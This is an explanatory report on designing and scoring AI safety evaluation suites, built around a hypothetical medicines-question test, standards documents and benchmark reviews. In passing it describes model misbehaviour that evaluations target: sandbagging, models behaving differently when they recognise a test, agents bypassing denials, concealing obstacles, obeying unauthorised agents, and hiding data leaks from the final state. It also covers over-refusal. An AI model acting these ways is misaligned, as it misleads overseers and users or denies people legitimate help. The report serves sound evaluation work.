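# Validity and Reproducibility of AI Safety Evaluation Suites

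## What a safety evaluation suite is and what is asked of it

A safety evaluation suite is a set of tests whose scores people use to judge how safe an AI system is. Most current suites target large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and software agents. Testers give a model a batch of prompts or tasks, record what it does, and summarize the results as a few percentages. Government institutes and outside researchers run such suites, but much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

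Those percentages inform large decisions. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, lists three: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should focus on. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the one before, it means that the new model scored better on safety tests, so the value of the claim depends on the design of those tests.

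### From construct to claim

A hypothetical company wants to know whether its general chat assistant handles questions about medicines safely. Its staff write 400 questions. In 200 of them, the person asking wants to cause harm, such as someone who plans to secretly sedate a flatmate. The rest are legitimate questions, such as a father asking how much paracetamol a 14-kilo child can take, or a nurse asking which painkillers are unsafe to take with a blood thinner.

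The construct is the abstract property the staff want to measure, in this case something like harmlessness in conversations about medicines. Nobody can observe harmlessness directly, so the staff have to define what counts as a sign of it. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers interested in its grants, puts this first, recommending that they state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail and why it matters.

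Each of the 400 questions is an item, meaning one test case. An item can also be a whole conversation or a task that an agent carries out with tools. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier evaluations prompted models the way a user asks a chatbot a question. The medicines suite is of that older type.

The harness is the software that presents the items to the model, gives it tools and records its responses. Anthropic's engineering guidance distinguishes this evaluation harness from the agent harness, or scaffold, which is the program that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs and passing on its tool calls. Testing "an agent" means testing the model and the scaffold together, so the score applies to the combination. If the medicines assistant can consult a drug database in one run but not in the next, the two runs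 test different systems, even though the model is the same.

The judge is the person, rule or model that then decides whether a response counts as a failure. A pharmacist might read the response, a rule might search it for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or a second language model might compare it with written instructions.

The metric turns 400 verdicts into numbers. The basic number is the failure rate, the share of items on which the judge finds the response unsafe. It applies to both halves of the suite, since a response is unsafe if it helps the would-be poisoner or gives the father the wrong dose. Anthropic uses a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a request with harmless intent and a high risk of unintended harm. The legitimate half also needs a number for over-refusal, which means declining a request that the assistant should have answered.

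A metric also fixes how many attempts the model gets, which can change the score substantially. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review of what developers publish, describes how Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of skill at AI research and development, with one attempt per task, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts. Repeated attempts also make a harmful answer more likely. If the medicines assistant answers some question harmfully on one try in fifty, a user who asks ten times has about an 18 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer at least once, provided the tries are independent.

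Many suites combine their rates into a single score. Suppose assistant A helps with 20 of the 200 harmful requests and refuses 60 of the 200 legitimate ones, while assistant B helps with 60 and refuses 20. If they make no other mistakes, both handle 320 of the 400 items correctly and score 80 per cent, even though B helps with three times as many harmful requests.

The last step is the claim that someone bases on the score. "The assistant helped with 20 of these 200 harmful requests, asked once each" stays close to the measurement, while "The assistant is safe on medicines" also covers users, languages and phrasings that nobody tested. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares evaluations with laboratory experiments and argues that a result can be valid without supporting the broader claim. In one of her examples, from biosecurity, a model's ability to spot errors that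 testers have added to published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The two skills may overlap, but the second needs separate evidence. Developers usually do not explain why they think their results indicate safety, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Suppose a tester asks a model for a lethal combination of medicines and does not get one. The model may not know one, it may know one and decline to give it, or it may have written the answer and a separate filter blocked it. The transcript can look much the same in all three cases, but each protection fails under different conditions. A more knowledgeable successor model removes the first, further training by a hostile user can remove the second, and the third disappears if somebody runs the model without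 the filter.

Testers therefore use three kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, a propensity test measures what it tends to do, and a safeguard test measures whether the protections around it hold when people attack them. The medicines suite is a propensity test. A capability test on the same subject would quiz the model on dangerous drug interactions, ideally using a version without refusal training. For a safeguard test, the company would hire people to try to get the 200 harmful requests past the assistant's defences by rewording, role-play or persistence.

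OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes current propensity tests for agents. The evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) include tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, whether models hide from users the obstacles that stopped them finishing a task, and whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

A careless tester makes different mistakes with each kind of test. In a capability test, poor prompts or missing tools lower the model's score, which can then be mistaken for evidence of safety. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, addresses this through its requirements on elicitation, the technical work of drawing out what a model can do. Signatories have to match at least the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the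 model, and to reproduce the tools and scaffolding of its expected use. They also have to minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The Code's provisions on access include the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Claims about what ordinary users will encounter require tests of a different version, because those users get the product with its mitigations switched on.

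Usage of the term "safety evaluation" varies. Anthropic uses it only for tests of propensity, meaning whether the model's response to a request makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, "model evaluations" cover capabilities, propensities and the effectiveness of mitigations. The wider usage is more practical because developers also use capability results to justify releases, arguing that a model cannot do enough damage to worry about.

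### Valid, reproducible, portable, informative

A suite is valid to the extent that its score is evidence for the claim somebody makes with it. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence for a claim about the construct, the property the suite is meant to measure. Discriminant validity is the degree to which the score does not merely reflect some other property. (An assistant that knows more pharmacology will give fewer wrong doses, so part of the medicines score may reflect general capability.) Internal validity is the soundness of the result within the test, and external validity is the degree to which the result holds outside it, especially in deployment.

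A suite is reproducible if others who follow the documented procedure on the same system get the same result within stated error. It is portable if people can run it on another model, language or system and its results still mean the same thing. A result is informative to the extent that it narrows uncertainty about the question the testers want to settle.

A suite can easily have one of the four and lack another. If a suite on suicide and self-harm measures only the refusal rate, its results are highly reproducible, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score in any laboratory. But such a model also fails to offer support or direct anyone towards human help, and Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts this as a failure in itself. The score is therefore repeatable but lacks construct validity. The medicines suite would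 have the same defect if the company dropped the legitimate half.

Observing real use has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. When OpenAI monitors its models on internal workloads, it sees them doing real tasks with real tools, so the results don't depend on an artificial test being realistic. But users, tasks and settings keep changing, which makes models harder to compare, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. An outsider also could not repeat last month's traffic. To make comparison easier, OpenAI has different models continue a fixed set of de-identified production conversations from the same point. This is somewhat less realistic, because for agent tasks another language model has to simulate the tool responses.

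Portability can fail even when reproducibility is perfect. OpenAI observes that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. Retesting the old model gives the same score, but the new model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Its score then doesn't mean the same thing as the old model's. Translating a suite can also undermine portability. If the medicines suite is translated for another country, a question about an over-the-counter drug may become a question about a drug that needs a prescription there.

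Portability matters more for some suites than for others. Builders of a generic test intend it to apply to a model regardless of the model's use, so it has to work across different uses and settings. A use-specific test serves one stated use, user group and setting, and may be worth having even if it works nowhere else. The medicines suite is somewhere between the two. Its subject is narrow, but a hospital that wanted to test an assistant for discharge nurses would have to write different questions.

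A suite can meet the first three criteria and still give its users almost no useful information. Suppose five competing assistants each refuse 199 or 200 of the 200 harmful requests. The result may be correct, repeatable and comparable across all five, but it does not help a buyer choose the safest one. The test has reached saturation, meaning the scores are so close to the limit of the scale that they no longer separate the systems.

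A suite can also be informative when its validity is flawed. In a study that OpenAI describes, models with a high rate of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test as a test) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they ignored warnings. Yet the models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. The test could therefore help someone choose between two models, even though it would mislead someone who needed the true rate of misbehaviour. This is a reason to ask which decision a suite serves before calling it good or bad.

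### What published standards require

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* has the most formal wording. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, and names four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code is optional. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission is due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

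Appendix 3.1 of the Code commits signatories to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. (The glossary cites Appendix 3.2, but that one covers elicitation.) Internal validity means results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological shortcomings that could undermine them. External validity means results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Reproducibility means the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions give consistent results.

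For each part the glossary lists ways in which a developer may demonstrate it. Under internal validity these include:

- large enough samples, with measures of statistical significance and power;
- control of confounding variables;
- keeping test data out of training, to prevent contamination (a model's exposure to test items or answers, in training or during the test);
- repeated runs under varied conditions;
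- detailed inspection of the model's outputs;
- blinding of human annotators, or a report of how far they agree.

To show external validity, a developer can document how the test environment diverges from the real-world context. To show reproducibility, it can point to a successful repetition by independent third parties, or securely release its data, code and methods to the EU's AI Office. These are examples, and the Code's definitions set no sample size or tolerated error, so two signatories could offer quite different evidence of the same property.

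Under the Code, scores can also affect how much further testing a model receives. A developer can skip independent external evaluation if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One of several conditions is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant light-weight benchmarks. A benchmark that understates the new model's capability could therefore help the developer qualify to skip the external evaluation that might have revealed the error.

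These three criteria predate the Code. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), published two months earlier, collects practices that may promote them and groups these practices by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. In its notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. It gave validity, transparency and reproducibility as the aims, and acknowledged that consistent practices to support them "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary.

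Anthropic's recommendations of November 2026 are narrower and more practical. According to Ryan, the company wants measurement specialists and subject experts to design evaluations together, and wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It recommends longer conversations, because people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. The medicines suite uses single questions, so it would miss such failures. Anthropic's three priorities are to define what is being measured before testing, to validate AI graders against human judgement, and to report uncertainty. It also warns that some tests run with standard safeguards disabled. After incidents of its own, the company temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

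| Document | Standing | Scope | Main demands or aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Optional route to compliance with the EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility |
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Automated benchmark evaluations of language models | Validity, transparency, reproducibility |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | One company's advice | Propensity to cause or contribute to harm | Construct validity, both types of failure, validated graders, stated uncertainty, documented configurations |

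Every row includes reproducibility or the documentation that makes it possible, but none includes portability. That may be tolerable for a regulator who examines one model at a time, but anyone who compares models from different companies or in different languages depends on portability.

The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international body that links government AI institutes, addresses reporting separately. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the network's series on good practice, argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. The network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover agent evaluations or adversarial tests of safeguards. Under its definition, those tests include automated refusal testing, which is a large part of what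 the medicines suite does. The document also does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations or interpret the results, so the company with the 400 questions would need other guidance on which questions to write and what it may conclude from the answers.

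## Defining the harm and choosing the test items

Before anyone at the medicines company writes a question, the staff have to define harm precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would usually reach the same verdict. Then they have to decide which questions will represent everything people might ask about medicines. Mistakes here are hard to repair later, because careful judging and a large sample can't make up for a suite that tests the wrong thing.

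### Writing an operational definition

Suppose a user has taken two tablets for a headache and asks whether to take two more. The assistant replies that this is usually fine after four hours. One marker passes the answer because it is right for many products, and another fails it because the assistant did not ask which tablets they were. An operational definition settles such cases in advance by naming things that a marker can observe in the response.

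*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a benchmark (a published test set with a fixed method of scoring) of 230 questions about whether an adult may take a given dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen. The main harm it defines is a false approval, in which the model answers yes to a dose that breaks the benchmark's limits, taken from product labels. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. The total stays within the general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit, so the answer clearly fails. Two annotators independently labelled all 230 questions and agreed on 222, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.945, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

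The definition achieves this clarity by narrowing its scope. Kousar and colleagues explicitly exclude children's doses, interactions with prescription drugs, diagnosis and chronic illness. The definition therefore doesn't cover the father with the 14-kilo child or the nurse whose patient takes a blood thinner. If the medicines company used it unchanged, it would get clear verdicts on only some of its questions.

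A definition can also miss the harm an assistant does by saying too little. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took their cases from 100 real consultations in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice. For each case they listed actions the physician might take, and specialists rated how appropriate each action was, using severity definitions from the World Health Organization. Both bad recommendations and missing good ones counted as errors. Depending on the model, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that recommends nothing. It had potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, but would have received a perfect score if they had counted only bad recommendations.

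With these examples in hand, the medicines company might decide that a response fails if it does any of the following:

- states or approves a dose, interval or combination that the official product information rules out for the person described;
- gives a definite answer when a deciding fact, such as a child's weight, is missing;
- helps someone who has expressed an intention to hurt somebody with a medicine;
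- leaves out advice to seek urgent help when the question describes a possible overdose.

The company should also write down what the definition leaves out, perhaps recreational drugs and veterinary medicines, and report the four kinds of failure separately. The definition still has gaps. A novelist who asks how a character could sedate a rival has expressed no intention to hurt anybody, so the assistant may answer in full under the third clause. The staff may accept that or rewrite the clause, but either way outsiders can see the decision and object to it.

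Evaluation designers also have to decide how to weight severity. If every failure counts equally, an assistant that lets an adult take ibuprofen half an hour early gets the same score as one that confirms a tenfold dose for a toddler. Rating severity from 1 to 5 doesn't solve this by itself, because anyone who averages the ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

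For doses, the company can defer to the official product information, but other parts of the definition have no such authority. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, so he organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation to raise agreement. Some of the five saw low agreement as a defect to remove, while others thought it reflected real differences of opinion about safety.

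Five interviews cannot show how common either view is, but the choice between them matters. Training annotators until they agree shows that people can learn the rule, but the rule may still be wrong. The result of a majority vote also depends on who votes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which men rated responses as less toxic than women did. The medicines company would probably do best to require near-complete agreement where the product information settles the matter, and to report the disagreement where it doesn't, for instance on how much to tell a 16-year-old who asks about sleeping pills.

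### Covering the space and drawing the items

The definition covers far more than 400 possible questions. Content validity is the degree to which the chosen items cover that full range. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) contrasts full coverage with coverage of "only an easily measurable subset". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while covering too little of its construct, so the scores alone will not reveal poor coverage.

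Checking coverage therefore requires a list from outside the suite. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues audit, takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Its developers compared three other benchmarks with the resulting list and found that the most comprehensive covered 71 per cent of the detailed categories. The medicines company could similarly check coverage against a poison centre's records of why people call.

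An outside list is also limited to what its compilers thought of, and a category can have many items that cover only a few kinds of case. Yu and colleagues describe work in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an act and playing a role in a story. One pharmacist might write fifty overdose questions, all in the voice of a calm adult with the packet in front of them.

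In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and grouped the methods of choosing items into four categories. The shares below add up to more than 100 per cent because many benchmarks combine methods.

| Sampling method | How the builder picks items | In the medicines suite | Benchmarks using it at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Takes a dataset that is already to hand | Questions from a pharmacy licensing exam | 39.3% |
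| Criterion | Takes items from a larger set by a stated rule | Logged questions that mention a medicine and an amount | 46.2% |
| Targeted | Maps the space and chooses items from particular parts of it | Ten questions for each pairing of medicine type and user type | 55.2% |
| Random | Defines the space and draws from it by chance | Medicines questions drawn by lot from last month's logs | 17.1% |

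Convenience sampling is a problem because somebody else chose the items for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's results would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, pharmacy examiners tend to supply every fact a candidate needs, whereas real parents can forget to mention the child's weight. A suite built from exam papers would therefore hardly test the second clause of the company's definition.

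Criterion sampling can include messages from real users, but only those whose wording matches the rule. A rule that selects messages naming a medicine and an amount will miss a question like "can I double up on the blue ones".

Random sampling is the most direct way to estimate how often the assistant fails in ordinary traffic, provided the logs represent that traffic. It is close to useless for rare harms. If one medicines question in 50,000 comes from somebody planning a poisoning, a random draw of 400 has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing even one. With targeted sampling, the staff can write 200 such questions, but the overall failure rate then describes a mixture that they invented. The company would do best to draw the legitimate half at random, write the harmful half by targeted sampling, and keep the two results apart. (Yu and colleagues propose weighting failure rates by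 how common each kind of request is in real use.)

DoseBench shows how much the mix of correct answers can affect a score. Kousar and colleagues took 145 questions from Reddit, filtering by keyword and then choosing by hand. They adapted 77 from existing datasets and wrote 8 themselves. Of the 230 questions, 74 have the correct answer yes, 114 have the correct answer no, and 42 lack a deciding fact or need clinical judgement. A program that answered no to everything would score 49.6 per cent, the same as the model Llama-3-8B.

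Two other small models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B, scored 53.0 and 44.8 per cent overall. Qwen was right on 21.6 per cent of the yes questions, 71.9 per cent of the no questions and 57.1 per cent of the ambiguous ones, while Mistral was right on 89.2, 29.8 and 7.1 per cent. If the test had contained 60 per cent yes questions, 30 per cent no and 10 per cent ambiguous, which is a plausible guess about what people ask, Qwen would have scored 0.6 × 21.6 + 0.3 × 71.9 + 0.1 × 57.1, or about 40 per cent, and Mistral about 63. Mistral would then have ranked above Qwen without any change to either model, even though it approved 60.5 per cent of the prohibited doses.

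The space of possible test items also includes different phrasings of the same question. Wu and colleagues added 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, in which physicians changed details that should not affect the right advice. Every model performed worse on the variants. A suite with only one tidy version of each question will therefore tend to overstate how well models perform.

### How published benchmarks handle these steps

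Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed those to 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model kept eight of the nine that a human would have kept. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445, which they coded with a long questionnaire.

The review found that 78.2 per cent of the papers define what they measure. Of those definitions, 47.8 per cent are contested, meaning that the term has several competing definitions or no clear one. The review gives "harmlessness" as an example from alignment research. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling was the only method for 12.3 per cent of the benchmarks and part of the method for another 27.0 per cent. The 27.0 per cent figure is often cited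 alone, including in the review's own recommendations, which understates how common the practice is. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These figures look more exact than they are. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement over 30 questions was a kappa of 0.524. This version of kappa, by Brennan and Prediger, is

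κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. The average includes some nearly clerical questions, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available, where kappa was 0.939. Agreement was much worse on the questions behind the best-known findings:

- whether the paper defines what it measures: 0.073;
- whether the definition is contested: 0.317;
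- how closely the task resembles real use: 0.146;
- which sampling methods the builders used: 0.122.

The first of these has two possible answers, so a kappa of 0.073 means that the reviewers agreed on about 54 per cent of papers. Two reviewers who answered yes at random 78 per cent of the time would agree on about 66 per cent. With so few papers coded twice, the shortfall may be due to chance, but 78.2 per cent is clearly a rough figure. The published agreement figures do not cover the question on statistical methods, although error bars should be easier to spot than a definition.

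The broad criticism probably holds, because even if the true share of benchmarks with complete real-world tasks were double the reported one, they would still be a small minority. The review's coverage is a bigger limitation for judging safety suites. It includes only conference papers up to 2024, so it misses benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review. Most of the benchmarks it covers also measure something other than safety. Reasoning accounts for 18.5 per cent of them and alignment for 8.1 per cent.

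Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks from conferences and preprints. They sorted the benchmarks into four classes using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk management tool based on whether testers are aware of a risk and whether anyone understands it from evidence.

- Known knowns (170 benchmarks) are documented risks that testers probe with preset triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The 200 harmful medicines requests belong here.
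- Known unknowns (33) are risks that testers expect without knowing the form they will take. These benchmarks mostly search for new cases, for example with a program that keeps rewording a request until the model complies.
- Unknown knowns (5) are problems that other fields have documented but safety testers overlook. Pharmacists know that a brand name can mean different drugs in different countries, and the medicines company may never have thought of it.
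- Unknown unknowns (2) are failures that nobody predicted. One of the two benchmarks lets several models interact and has revealed unplanned herd behaviour.

The classification depends heavily on the coder's judgment. A program that searches for new jailbreaks can count as a known unknown because its results are unpredictable, or as a known known because jailbreaks are already well known. The matrix classifies risks, but coders often distinguish benchmarks by how they generate their items. The last class is also nearly empty by definition. Testers are already aware of any risk for which someone can write items and a scoring rule, so only an open-ended search can qualify.

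The coding procedure doesn't show how large the problem is. After a trial on 10 items, one author coded each benchmark, a second reviewed the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A reviewer who can see the first label will probably accept some labels they would not have chosen independently. Yu and colleagues describe the exact counts as "indicative trends". They also stopped adding benchmarks when new batches brought no new patterns, which is a reasonable way to find out which practices exist but a poor basis for exact percentages.

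Even so, the main imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain easily. If a quarter of the 170 belonged in other classes, about 128 would remain, still well over half. But the difference between 5 and 2 is too small to interpret.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 use single-turn exchanges and 186 use a fixed dataset. Pass/fail proportions are the main or only metric in 166 (79 per cent). Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled basis for their grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. In the other 22, the grades come from the developers' own judgement or from a language model, or have no stated rationale. Only 72 of the 210 list the risks they leave out, though a paragraph would be enough to do so.

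Neither review shows how companies test their own products. The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed said they did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Outsiders mostly can't check whether the definitions and items in internal suites are better or worse than those in published ones.

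### What the items measured and what people claim

Batalis suggests two questions for any evaluation: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? She borrows them from the sessions in which graduate students critique scientific papers. In her laboratory example, a treatment leaves cells with less of a certain protein. The test measured only the amount of protein, so it doesn't establish that the treatment suppresses production. The cells may be breaking the protein down faster.

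Test formats create the same kind of gap. Batalis observes that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos would pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane, so a multiple-choice score is evidence of recognition more than recall.

Her questions are useful even for a careful benchmark like DoseBench. Its main result is that models approve between 14.0 and 60.5 per cent of prohibited doses. Kousar and colleagues had each model choose between yes, no and ambiguous, asked every question five times and kept the most common answer. A model that approves a dangerous dose in two runs and rejects it in three therefore counts as safe on that question, although a user who asks once might get one of the two bad answers. The percentages are a poor estimate of what happens to users. They could be too low for this reason, or too high because an assistant in ordinary conversation could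 ask which product the user has.

Another finding from the same study is better supported. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, 53.0 and 54.3 per cent, but their false-approval rates were 14.0 and 48.2 per cent. A fair comparison on the same items is enough to show that models with similar accuracy can make very different errors, even if those items don't resemble the public's questions.

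Wu and colleagues describe their result more cautiously, as *potential* for severe harm if a physician applied the advice directly. This caution matters because, in their own randomised study of 101 physicians, those with AI assistance often left out valuable recommendations that the model had made. The quality of the care therefore differed from the quality of the advice.

The data from Bean and colleagues suggest that such gaps arise more often because researchers wrongly assume that their items cover their definition than because they claim more than the definition allows. Asked whether a paper's claims were consistent with the scope of its definition, the reviewers answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. This was one of the questions on which they agreed best, with a kappa of 0.854.

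The medicines company could make that mistake without exaggerating anything. Its definition of harm covers "the person described", which includes children, pregnant women and people with failing kidneys. If nearly all 400 questions are about healthy adults, they don't support the claim that "the assistant rarely breaks our definition of harm", even though the claim matches the definition. The company can either have a pharmacist write the missing questions, which will take some weeks, or limit the claim to healthy adults.

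## Scoring the responses

Someone now has to judge each of the 400 answers from the medicines company's assistant against the written definition of failure. The choice of judge and the method of combining the verdicts can change the reported failure rate by a large factor, even though the answers stay the same.

### From a response to a verdict

Exact match, the simplest method, uses a program to compare the response with a stored answer. This works for DoseBench because the model has to choose between yes, no and ambiguous. Anyone can repeat the procedure, but patients don't ask questions in that format. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even with the arrangement of the answer options. Some benchmarks are more lenient and search a longer response for the right answer. *Establishing Best Practices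 in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that such leniency would let an agent pass τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by listing every possible answer.

Refusal detection, which searches responses for stock phrases of refusal, can misclassify both harmful and safe responses. It counts "I can't recommend this, but most adults would need about 40 tablets" as a refusal because of the opening words, although the response gives the dangerous information. "Ring an ambulance now and keep the packet" counts as compliance because it contains no refusal phrase.

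A rubric is a list of criteria that a reader applies. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations recommends separate pass/fail questions over a single score that mixes several dimensions. The medicines company turns each of the four clauses of its definition into a question. If two pharmacists disagree about an answer, the staff can see which clause they disagree on.

Human raters can apply a rubric to any phrasing, but they may go easier on a product they like. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that take audio input, guarded against this by blinding its annotators to which model had produced a response, whether the safeguard was on, and what the automated judge had decided. The main drawback of human rating is cost. A pharmacist can mark 400 answers once, but probably not every week as the company updates its assistant.

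Most recent research on scoring is about language models used as judges. These judges are fast and can handle unusual wording, but they make mistakes of their own. Anthropic's guidance lists "circular AI-as-judge", in which a model grades itself or a related model, as a common fault in evaluations.

An agent's actions may matter more than what it writes. If the medicines assistant could order repeat prescriptions, a program could inspect the order database after each task and compare it with the correct end state. This avoids arguments about wording, but *Establishing Best Practices* found that an agent could pass τ-bench tasks by doing nothing. That flaw is a particular problem in safety tests, where the correct outcome is often that nothing happens. An agent that crashes at the first step deletes no files and leaks no records, so it looks safe.

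The end state can also hide misconduct. OpenAI's alignment evaluations also check for agents that expose sensitive data. An agent could copy a patient's record to the wrong place and delete the copy before finishing, leaving no trace in the final database. A judge has to read the log of the agent's actions to catch this, and compare the agent's messages with the log to catch a false report.

### Refusal rate and over-refusal

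Refusal rate is limited as a safety score because it measures only the form of a response, while the company defines harm by a response's content and likely effects. It is attractive because a program can calculate it and because refusing is often the right response, such as when someone asks for help with a poisoning.

A model can refuse consistently and still respond badly in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's account of how it protects users' wellbeing describes testing single messages in three groups: clearly concerning ones, such as a user in crisis asking for details of methods; benign ones, such as questions about suicide prevention research; and ambiguous ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate on the concerning messages but leave the user in crisis without support, which Anthropic counts as a failure.

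A good response to the same user withholds the method, responds to the person's distress and directs them to human help, but it may contain none of the phrases that a refusal detector searches for. The metric can therefore rank the two models in the wrong order, which is worse than failing to separate them. A high refusal rate is bad on the benign messages, and nobody can say in advance what the rate should be on the ambiguous ones.

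Anthropic takes a similar view of biology and cybersecurity, where it says that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". It wants models to engage with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that could help someone cause harm. A scorer who can record only "refused" or "complied" cannot give credit for a response that does both.

Over-refusal needs its own score because a developer can always reduce harmful compliance by making the model refuse more. Anthropic's guidance also counts hedging as over-refusal. If the father who asks about paracetamol gets three paragraphs of warnings and no dose, the assistant has failed him even though it didn't refuse to answer.

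There is also no neutral way to combine the two scores. Assistant A from the start of the report helped with 10 per cent of harmful requests and refused 30 per cent of legitimate ones, while assistant B helped with 30 per cent and refused 10 per cent. If these rates hold in real use and one question in 50,000 is harmful, then 250,000 questions will include five harmful ones. A would give one fewer harmful answer than B but refuse about 50,000 more legitimate questions. The company may still prefer A if the harmful answer could kill someone, or B if some of those 50,000 people would make dangerous guesses without advice. A buyer can judge which harm is worse only if the company publishes both rates.

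### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the company uses a model judge, and the judge flags 8 per cent of the assistant's responses as unsafe. To interpret this figure, the company needs to know the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of truly unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of truly safe responses it passes. The company estimates both by having pharmacists label a sample of responses, called a calibration set, and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts.

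*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. The judge's flags come from two sources: unsafe responses that it catches and safe responses that it wrongly flags. If θ is the true failure rate, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

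Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges, together with a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of the calibration set.

If the company's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true failure rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4 per cent, half the flagged rate of 8 per cent. Of every 1,000 responses, the judge would correctly flag 32 of the 40 failures and wrongly flag 48 of the other 960.

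| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Truly safe | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

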